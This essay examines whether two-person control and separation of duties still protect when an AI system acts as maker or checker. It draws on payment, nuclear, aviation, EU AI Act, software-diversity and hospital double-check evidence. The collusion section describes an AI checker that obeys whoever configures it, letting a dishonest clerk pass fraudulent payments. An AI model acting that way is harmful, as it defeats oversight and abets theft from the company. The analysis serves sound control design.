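# Two-Person Control and Separation of Duties When AI Replaces a Human Checker

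## What two-person control and separation of duties are for

Under two-person control, an act can go ahead only if two authorised parties each take part in it or approve it. Companies apply this rule to large payments, and the US military applies it to nuclear weapons. Airliners fly with two pilots, and many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A related rule, separation of duties, splits a process so that no single party can start, approve and carry out the same transaction. Organisations wrote both rules with people in mind, but AI systems can now do part of the second person's work, and sometimes the first person's as well. Whether the rules still provide the same protection depends on what the second person was there to do.

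An ordinary payment illustrates both rules. A supplier sends a manufacturer an invoice for €80,000. A clerk in accounts payable enters the supplier's name, account number and the amount, attaches the invoice and submits the payment for checking. The clerk is the maker, the party that prepares the action. A colleague, the checker, compares the payment with the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's bank details on file. If the account number doesn't match, the checker sends the payment back. For a small invoice, the checker's approval would be enough, and the software would pass the payment to the bank. At €80,000, the company also requires an approver, typically a finance manager whose signing limit covers the sum and who mainly considers whether the company should be paying this supplier so much. The manager releases the payment. At the end of the month, someone who had no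 part in these steps reconciles the bank statement with the ledger.

Two-person control means that two people, such as a clerk and a checker, must both act on the same payment. Separation of duties is the wider practice of dividing related tasks among different people. For example, the clerk who pays invoices cannot add a new supplier to the files, and the employee who reconciles the account cannot make payments from it. Either rule can exist without the other. Two missile officers who must turn their keys together are under two-person control, but they do the same job, so their duties are not separated. A shop where one employee orders stock and another pays for it has separated duties, though no single act requires both employees.

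Practical guidance often fails to distinguish two-person control from separation of duties. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4*, a vendor's copy of cybersecurity guidance for US defence contractors, starts from the principle that no one person should run a critical task from beginning to end. But its first example is a manager who gives the same log review to two people, which duplicates the task instead of dividing it. The difference matters once software is involved. Separation of duties largely concerns which account may do what, and an administrator can withhold a permission from an AI agent much as from a clerk. Two-person control, however, depends on the second party's judgement of the act itself.

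### The jobs a second person does

Mammograms are read twice almost entirely to catch honest errors, since a radiologist gains nothing by overlooking a small tumour. The programme adds a second radiologist because people miss things, and two of them may not miss the same things. Two measures describe how well this works. The miss rate is the share of bad items that a checker lets through. Error correlation is the degree to which two checkers miss the same items, beyond what chance would give. Even a second reader with a low miss rate adds little if the error correlation is high.

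In payments, the main purpose of a second person is to stop deliberate abuse. The checker also catches typing mistakes, but the company would want a second person even if the maker never made a mistake, because the maker might be a thief. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers separation of duties in control AC-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems. The control's discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, gives the aim as reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Separation of duties therefore doesn't stop a maker and a checker who conspire. It relies on an assumption that the Missouri Office of Administration states in its guideline for state agencies, that malicious collusion between two or more authorised individuals is much less likely than misconduct by one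 person alone. That seems right for people, because a thief who approaches a colleague risks being reported. It is much less obvious when the checker is a program, which a dishonest employee might mislead or reconfigure without needing an accomplice.

Two-person control of nuclear weapons guards against both mistakes and abuse. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says its purpose is to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Abuse is probably the main concern, judging by whom the military keeps off the teams. Members must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for trustworthiness as well as fitness. A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. That access covers particularly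 sensitive data on how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards. Someone with that knowledge might be the most expert checker available, so excluding them makes sense only if the main worry is what a member might do on purpose.

In an airliner cockpit, the second person must also be able to take over if the first becomes incapacitated, a job that hardly exists in the other settings. A payment can wait if its checker falls ill, but a pilot who falls ill in flight needs a replacement already on board. US certification rules, as republished on the site CustomsMobile, include the incapacitation of a crew member among the factors for setting an aircraft's minimum crew wherever the operating rules require at least two pilots. On most flights, the second pilot's work is monitoring and catching slips. A warning system can do some of that monitoring, but it cannot land the aircraft. Taking over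 is therefore arguably the job that makes a second pilot necessary, and so the hardest to give up.

All these controls share responsibility between people, though that is never their main purpose. Two names on the record give an investigator two people to question, and neither person has to carry a grave decision alone. But sharing can also lead to social loafing, which means putting in less effort because someone or something else shares the task: the checker signs quickly because the maker is reliable, and the maker takes less care because a checker will look. When the partner is a machine, a related fault is automation bias, which means relying on the machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of examining the work oneself. An AI system also cannot bear its share of responsibility in the ordinary sense, since nobody can dismiss it or put it on trial, so that share falls back on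 the remaining person or on whoever deployed the system.

### How a rule can arrange the two

A rule that requires two parties leaves much unspecified, including what the checker knows. In an independent check, the checker works without seeing the first party's answer, while in a primed check, the checker has already seen or heard it. The payment checker is primed almost by definition, because the task is to check a form the maker has filled in. To make the check more independent, a bank can have the checker retype the account number from the invoice and use software to compare the two entries. Screening programmes differ on whether the second radiologist sees the first one's opinion. An independent check requires a full second examination, whereas a primed check is quicker but the checker may repeat the first party's mistake.

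The two people can act in sequence or at the same time. With payments, the checker begins after the maker finishes, perhaps a day later. That gives the checker time to think, but it also leaves a gap in which somebody could alter the payment after approval unless the software locks it. Launch officers act simultaneously. American missile silos enforce this with hardware as well as regulation, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, by placing two keys too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval. This placement relies entirely on the limits of human reach. A program with access to both switches could send both signals in the same millisecond, so a software equivalent would need separate credentials under separate control.

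The two rules also differ in what happens when a checker does nothing. If both people must approve, a payment that one of them never opens stays in the queue. If either person may stop the act, it goes ahead unless somebody objects, so an inattentive checker does far more damage. The two arrangements can look alike on an organisation chart. Medical screening can use a version of the rule that both must approve. If one reader's suspicion is enough to recall a woman for more tests, both readers must be satisfied before she gets the all-clear.

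Rules can also be combined. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how this works in US land-based missile forces, where a squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys, but "votes" from two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. The two-key rule guards against a lone officer who wants to launch, while the voting rule allows a launch even if some crews cannot or will not take part. Neither rule applies to the launch order itself, which only the president can give.

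Requiring two people also makes an act slower, and sometimes impossible when one of them is missing. The Air Force instruction therefore permits a breach when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, though war-plan exercises do not count as emergencies. Missouri's guideline requires an agency too small to split its roles to compensate with other measures, such as more auditing and closer personnel security.

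### Who may be the second party

NIST words its two main controls differently. AC-5, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it will separate, and to define access authorisations to match. The accompanying discussion describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". A software account can hold a role, but this wording leaves only a little room for AI, because the same passage refers to security personnel, meaning people, when it requires that those who administer access do not also administer audits.

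AC-3(2), dual authorization, is stricter. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, requires only that an organisation enforce dual authorisation for the privileged commands or other actions it chooses. In the accompanying discussion, NIST adds that two authorised individuals must give approval, that organisations should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and that they should weigh the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. NIST also includes dual authorisation in its controls for protecting audit information, changing systems, deleting backups and wiping storage media. Most of these actions are hard to undo or could destroy evidence of another action.

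Neither control specifies whether an AI agent may count as one of the two people. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (a September 2026 executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" for AI) lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases, but the outline it offers for discussion covers predictive AI, not agents.

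American aviation law is less flexible. For airlines, Section 121.385 of Title 14, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires at least two pilots, a pilot in command and a second in command. Where the rules call for two functions that each need an airman certificate, one airman cannot meet the requirement by performing both at once. The same wording appears in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 6 February 2026. For smaller commercial operations under Part 135, eCFR's *§ 135.99 Composition of flight crew* requires a second in command on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, so the law already lets the need for a second pilot vary with how many lives are at stake. Neither section adjusts its minimum for automation.

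The nuclear two-person concept has the most demanding description of the second party. The U.S. Air Force has each organisation mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must be certified and trained, know the task's safety and security requirements, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, so a guard who merely stands in the room does not count. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the idea by access instead: no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. An AI system watching through a camera might one day meet the Air Force's detection requirement, but it is less clear whether it could physically stop a technician. The Air Force instruction requires two individuals in any case.

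Only the EU AI Act starts from a situation that already includes an AI system. For high-risk systems in general, it requires that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and halt the system, and that they stay aware of automation bias. This is either-may-stop oversight. It is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, where a person must approve an action before it takes effect, and even that requires only one person.

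Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification systems. Recital 17, in the copy at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes these as systems that identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing a face or other biometric data with a database. The definition excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two natural persons "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Because both must be natural persons, neither the system that produced the match nor a second AI system can count as one of the two.

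The two-person requirement gives less protection than it appears to. Recital 73, also at Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They must verify the match separately, so they may well be independent of each other, but both start from the machine's answer and are in that sense primed by it. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are probably the fields with the most reason to use such systems.

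Article 14(5) does not apply yet either. The amending regulation of July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for this class of system, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms it. Systems already on the market by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

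### Three pairings

Once an AI system can fill either place, three pairings are possible: human–human, human–AI and AI–AI. Most of these rules presuppose a human–human pair. In a human–AI pair, it matters which place the AI system takes. Suppose that an AI agent reads the €80,000 invoice and fills in the payment, and a person approves it. The company can truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop, but it has gone from two people to one. If the clerk instead prepares the payment and an AI system checks it, the system may compare account numbers more carefully than any colleague would, but how it responds when the clerk is lying is an open question.

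In an AI–AI pair, one AI system approves what another has prepared or decided. If both systems run on the same underlying model, they may misread a forged invoice in the same way, even if each has its own account, permissions and log entry, and all of these are in order. A person might not look at the invoice until the month-end reconciliation.

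## Theory: how much a second checker adds

The two checkers' miss rates and the correlation between their errors determine how much the second checker adds. Suppose that two people check payments, that each misses 10% of the faulty ones, and that a faulty payment goes out only if both pass it. Out of 1,000 faulty payments, the first person lets 100 through. If the second person's misses are independent of the first's, the second catches 90 of those 100 and ten go out, a joint miss rate of 1%. If both people miss exactly the same payments, the second catches none of the 100 and the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

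Most pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the error correlation, the chance that both checkers miss a bad item is:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the result for independent checkers, and the second accounts for the overlap in their misses. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two checkers' scores across bad items, where a checker scores 1 for an item it misses and 0 for one it catches. The square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same result for a pair of programs, with the second term written as a covariance.

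At φ = 0.3, the two people jointly miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, of faulty payments. The second person still stops nearly two-thirds of what the first lets through, but 37 faulty payments go out instead of ten. The same formula applies to pairs that include an AI system. All the inputs here are illustrative.

| Pair | Miss rates | φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, independent | 10% and 10% | 0 | 1% |
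| Two people | 10% and 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| A person and an AI system | 10% and 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| The same pair, after the person slackens | 20% and 5% | 0.3 | 3.6% |
| Two similar AI systems | 5% and 5% | 0.8 | about 4% |

Replacing one person with a more accurate AI system helps, but the gain almost disappears if the remaining person starts to miss twice as much. Although each AI system is twice as accurate as a person, the two systems together do slightly worse than the two people, because the second system catches only about a fifth of what the first misses.

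The 3.6% figure may be too high or too low, because it assumes that φ stays at 0.3 as the person becomes less careful. If the person's extra misses were random, the joint rate would rise only to about 2.7%. But someone with automation bias looks less closely at the payments that the AI system has passed, including all the ones it has wrongly passed. In the extreme case, the person catches none of these, and the joint rate reaches 5%, the same as for the AI system alone. Laboratory experiments have measured how much less careful people become when they work with a machine, but this calculation depends just as much on which errors they miss as a result.

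### Why separate checkers miss the same items

Two checkers who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. They defined an input's difficulty, θ, as the probability that a program written to the specification will fail on it. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the programs usually fail together more often than they would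 if their failures were independent overall.

The same reasoning applies to people checking payments. Suppose that 90% of faulty payments are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 82%. Each checker's average miss rate is again 10%. But both miss 6.8% of faulty payments, a φ of 0.64, even though neither influences the other. A payment that the first checker has missed is probably a hard one, so the second is likely to miss it too. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. Five of them would still all miss 3.7% of faulty payments, whereas five checkers whose misses were statistically independent would all miss 0.001%.

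Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in one of their numerical examples, where each program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When they allowed for some inputs being harder than others, they needed seventeen programs to reach that rate.

They also doubted that a single correlation number could capture all of this, since the overlap probably varies from input to input. This is a limitation of φ, because a company might measure it on ordinary mistakes and then face a forger who sends only the hard kind of invoice. In the example above, two checkers would miss 67% of those.

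Difficulty can also come from the circumstances rather than the item. When shared conditions cause several components to fail, engineers call it common-cause failure. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, two payment checkers may both be working through a month-end rush, or comparing invoices with the same corrupted supplier file.

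Engineers often summarise such dependence with a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, β roughly equals φ. In the hardware data that Littlewood cites, β ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. An assumed φ of 0.3 is therefore not unusually high by engineering standards, although hardware data can't establish φ for people or AI systems.

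### Choosing checkers that differ

If checkers fail together because they find the same cases hard, an organisation can look for two that struggle with different cases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. In the extended model, each input has a separate difficulty for each method. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative.

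Suppose the second payment checker also misses 82% of a hard tenth and 2% of the rest, but the two checkers' hard tenths don't overlap. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.36%, compared with 1% for independent checkers. A person and an AI system might have less overlap in the payments they find hard than two people do. The software might compare account numbers without tiring, while the person might realise that the company never ordered the goods.

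Any claim of negative correlation needs evidence in each case. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application, though they thought that different methods would normally overlap less than identical ones. A different kind of checker can also add less than a second person if it misses more faults. A completely independent checker that misses 40% of faulty payments, paired with a person who misses 10%, gives a joint miss rate of 4%. Replacing that checker with a second person who misses 10%, with φ = 0.3, gives a slightly better rate of 3.7%.

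Keeping checkers different can have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Improving the checkers may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. Similarly, if a company trained an AI checker on its human checkers' past decisions, the training could improve the AI but make it more like them.

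### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and they produced 27 programs.

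Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and a total of 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

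In one pair, an Irvine program failed on all 323 cases that a Virginia program failed on, and on 613 others. As a second checker, the Irvine program would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures. Yet φ for this pair is only about 0.59, because φ cannot reach 1 when two checkers have different miss rates. A moderate φ can therefore occur even when the second checker misses everything the first one misses.

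Correlation also matters more as checkers improve. Two checkers that each miss one item in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if their errors were independent. A φ of 0.2 raises that to about 200 in a million.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs.

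The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree programs. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

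Even so, Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the same data, systems of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. But some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Redundancy therefore helps on average, but that average is a poor basis for claims about one particular pair.

Measuring how often a particular pair of checkers fails together takes a lot of testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For aircraft software, which must fail far less often, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent. A company checking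 payments doesn't need that level of assurance, but it would still have to plant many faulty payments to find out how often both of its checkers miss the same ones.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions easy to produce. A second version is still useful only if it fails on different inputs from the first. The table's φ of 0.8 for two similar AI systems is an assumption, but researchers have measured error correlation between language models directly.

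### The price in false alarms

If either checker can stop a payment, both checkers' false alarms hold up good payments, a drawback that miss rates don't measure. Suppose each checker wrongly stops 5% of good payments. Together they would stop 9.75% if their false alarms were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, more of the false alarms would fall on the same payments, and the figure would drop to 8.3%.

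Because most payments are good, even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 payments are faulty. One checker stops 90 of these and about 5,000 good payments. If either of two checkers can stop a payment, together they stop about 96 faulty payments and 8,300 good ones. The second checker catches six more faulty payments but adds 3,300 false alarms. The company could instead stop a payment only when both checkers object. That would cut the false alarms to about 1,700, but 16 faulty payments would go out, compared with 10 under a single checker.

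Correlation reduces false alarms as well as the benefit of the second check. Two AI systems with the same 5% false-alarm rate and a correlation of 0.8 would stop just under 6% of good payments. Their frequent agreement may only mean that the second system is repeating the first, even if a manager might welcome it.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on whether it is safe to stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns signals red when their results differ, which delays trains but endangers nobody. On the Airbus A310, the computers controlling the slats and flaps disconnected if their outputs differed for too long, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. Eckhardt and Lee, with flight control in mind, assumed there was no safe state and counted even detected failures as failures. A payment is more like the railway case because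 it can usually wait.

### Redundancy that backfires

People may work differently when there is another checker, but the formula treats each checker's miss rate as fixed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led politicians and experts to call for more guards at nuclear sites. He warned that adding guards could reduce security in three ways. Common-mode error occurs when an added part makes the whole system fail, as when a new guard is working for the attackers. Social shirking, which is much the same as social loafing, means doing less because others share the work. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the extra protection makes them seem safe.

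All three effects could arise when a company adds an AI checker. The software might give an attacker a new way into the payment system, the clerk might stop reading invoices, and managers might raise the number of payments each clerk must handle. Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of a second check depends on their size.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how shirking is modeled. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no security. Bunn changed only the form of the penalty, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The group's effectiveness then rose to about 92% and declined only slowly after that. He considered this version more plausible because many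 facilities employ large numbers of guards, and the facilities' managers evidently don't think this makes the guards useless.

Even Sagan's harsher version is fairly encouraging for a two-person rule. One guard is 75% effective. With two guards, each is only 60% effective, but the chance that at least one does the job rises to 84%. Adding a third guard starts to lower that chance. However, this calculation treats the guards' failures as independent, and a high correlation between them could remove the gain.

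Bunn also argued that adding guards could make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so reinforcements could make them more willing to stay, and a larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. He agreed with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance, but noted that no public data showed how strongly. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking. But a simulation can only work out the consequences of its assumptions, so it cannot supply the missing data. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a Stanford panel, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insider threats there was.

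### Collusion

Deliberate abuse needs a separate calculation, because a dishonest checker passes a bad payment on purpose rather than overlooking it. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Suppose 1% of a company's staff would join in a fraud. If one person can make a payment alone, the company is exposed to that 1%. If a payment needs two people and the company pairs them at random, both are willing in 0.01% of pairs, or one in 10,000. The checkers' accuracy matters little, because even two mediocre checkers provide this protection as long as they are honest and would notice an obvious fraud.

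The 0.01% figure holds only if the thief cannot choose the checker. Among 50 colleagues, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would be willing to help, and a thief who can choose the checker needs only one. The risk of being reported discourages such a search, as does the rotation of duties that NIST suggests.

If the checker is replaced with an AI system that obeys whoever configures it, a maker who can change its settings or instructions needs no accomplice. The risk then returns to 1%, even if the system never misses an honest mistake. An AI system that refused dishonest instructions could restore some of the protection, but its accuracy on ordinary errors is no evidence that it would refuse.

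The company can also put someone other than the maker in charge of the configuration. A fraud then needs two dishonest people again, and the risk goes back to 0.01% if their honesty is independent. But the second person is now the administrator, who may never look at individual payments and whose settings may apply to all of them.

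## Hospital observation: how well two human checkers do

The miss rates in the payment examples were assumptions. Hospitals can supply real ones, because nurses often work in pairs when they give medicines, and researchers have observed them and counted the mistakes. An AI checker on a ward would replace the second nurse, so her actual performance is the baseline.

In a typical double check, one nurse reads the order on the patient's chart, works out the dose and prepares the drug. A second nurse then verifies the drug, the dose and the patient before the first nurse gives the drug. Ideally, the second nurse checks independently of the first.

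### What observers saw in Sydney

One of the most detailed counts comes from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They noted what each nurse gave and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared these notes with the children's charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for timing errors.

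Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and it told nurses not to share details that could steer the checker. Nurses nearly always had a second person check the dose, but only 36 doses (1%) got an independent check. For 92.5%, the checker was primed with such details in at least one step. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

These checks made no measurable difference. The nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The rates are so high partly because the definition of an error includes small departures from procedure. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible, especially as only 231 doses went without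 a complete check. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year.

Double checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to have one for 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Only seven of these optional checks were independent, so priming can't be the whole reason the mandatory checks achieved so little. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check already has a doubt and directs her colleague to it. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits that explanation, but nurses who ask may also be more careful in general.

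### Comparing like with like

Wards tend to require double checks for the drugs that are easiest to get wrong. In the Sydney study, drugs with a mandatory check had about twice the error rate of the others, so a simple comparison across all 5,140 doses would have made double-checking appear to increase errors. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, but some bias may remain within each group because nurses may be more likely to ask a colleague to check a difficult dose.

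*Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), an Italian survey of 89 units, is hard to interpret. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs, the ones most likely to cause serious harm if misused, had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check didn't differ significantly from those that checked every drug, and they should have done worst if the checks explained the result. The survey did not adjust for differences between the units, and some may have sicker babies or report their errors more faithfully.

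A hospital can avoid part of this problem by changing its rule and comparing the same ward before and after. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), a newsletter article, describes a paediatric intensive care unit that moved from double to single checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 37,968 doses, double checks did not reduce medication events, length of stay or deaths. A double check took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a single check, and a nurse typically spent several minutes looking for a colleague. However, the unit counted only the events that staff reported, so it missed any errors they didn't notice.

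The measured error rate can depend more on how researchers count errors than on how many people check. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* summarises a classic trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That trial relied on charts and incident reports, whereas the observers in Sydney found hundreds of errors per 1,000 doses. The drugs, patients and definitions differed too, but a count that misses most errors is weak evidence of how many a second nurse prevents. Direct observation has its own bias, because nurses may take more care and follow the rules more closely when watched.

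Few studies overcome all these difficulties. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases and found 13 relevant studies, of which only three were of good quality. By their reading, one of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* disputes this summary and counts both good-quality studies that tested effectiveness as favourable to double checking. The disagreement is over a small simulation trial with large but imprecise effects.

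### Planted errors

Simulations avoid the problem of risky drugs getting more checks, because researchers decide at random who works with a second checker. They also plant the errors, so they know how many there are to find. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) used this method with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. This is the trial that PSQH and the reviewers interpret differently. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial in the care of a simulated patient.

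A larger simulation trial, published in March 2026, tested checks that were meant to be fully independent. Eighty-two nurses from two paediatric hospitals took part in 41 two-hour sessions, with two nurses in each. Both nurses worked under single checking and independent double checking, in random order, and the sessions included 640 opportunities to detect an error.

| Simulation | Errors found with a single check | Errors found with a double check |
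|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| 2026 trial, nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The 2018 wrong-dose results rest on small numbers: 14 of the 21 pairs who double-checked missed the wrong dose, compared with 20 of 22 in the single-check group. The drug also differed between the groups. The double checks used insulin, and the single checks used midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may be warier of insulin whether or not a double check is required.

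The 2026 trial allows a rough estimate of error correlation. A nurse checking alone missed about 34% of the errors. If two such nurses missed errors independently, both would miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. The joint-miss formula then gives a φ of about 0.5, well above the 0.3 assumed for two people in the payment example. Requiring these nurses to check separately did not by itself make their errors statistically independent.

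That estimate assumes that each nurse is as careful in a pair as alone, but in the trial, early-career nurses detected 26% more errors alone than as the first checker in a pair. This is social loafing, and it may explain why double checking didn't help them. Their lower detection rate in pairs could be chance, but it shows no sign of the gain that experienced nurses had. Some of the apparent correlation is therefore probably reduced effort, and a nurse who checks first could also make less effort when the second checker is an AI system.

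### How the second check fails

*Independent Double Checks* (2019), from the American safety organisation the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives a simple example of priming. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that this is five units of insulin. Many staff don't regard this as a fault. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter considered independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

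Checkers also sign for steps they haven't performed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), which planted hazards in a simulation of giving opioids, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. 48% of staff checked the dosage, the most common item, and no other item reached 30%. A hospital that looked only at signatures could have recorded these as completed double checks.

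Observers in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it. Other errors arose after the check, when a nurse calculated an infusion rate or programmed a pump, so checking the prepared drug could not have caught them. Only 3% of departures from correct procedure happened while nurses were giving the drug, but these made up a third of the departures that contributed most to clinically significant errors.

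A checker may notice a possible error and still not stop it. A junior nurse may hesitate to challenge a senior colleague. In the 2018 simulation, some second nurses falsely reassured or hurried a partner who had raised a concern, which made her less likely to act on it. The joint-miss formula leaves out this possibility because it treats every error that either checker notices as stopped.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available colleague led nurses to skip or weaken checks. Nurses also deliberately skipped checks when they thought the risk was low or trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. This may be a sensible use of limited time, but it removes the check in cases where nobody expects a mistake.

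Clear instructions can help a second checker catch errors. In one simulation in ISMP's table, second nurses using a checklist found 15% of wrong-patient errors when the list didn't tell them to verify the patient's identity and 80% when it did. ISMP also cites detection rates of 95%, but those come from checks of dispensing and medication orders, so they are a poor guide to how many errors a nurse would catch at a busy bedside. ISMP advises saving double checks for the few tasks where a mistake would be most dangerous and another person could realistically find it.

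### Barcode scanners as the second checker

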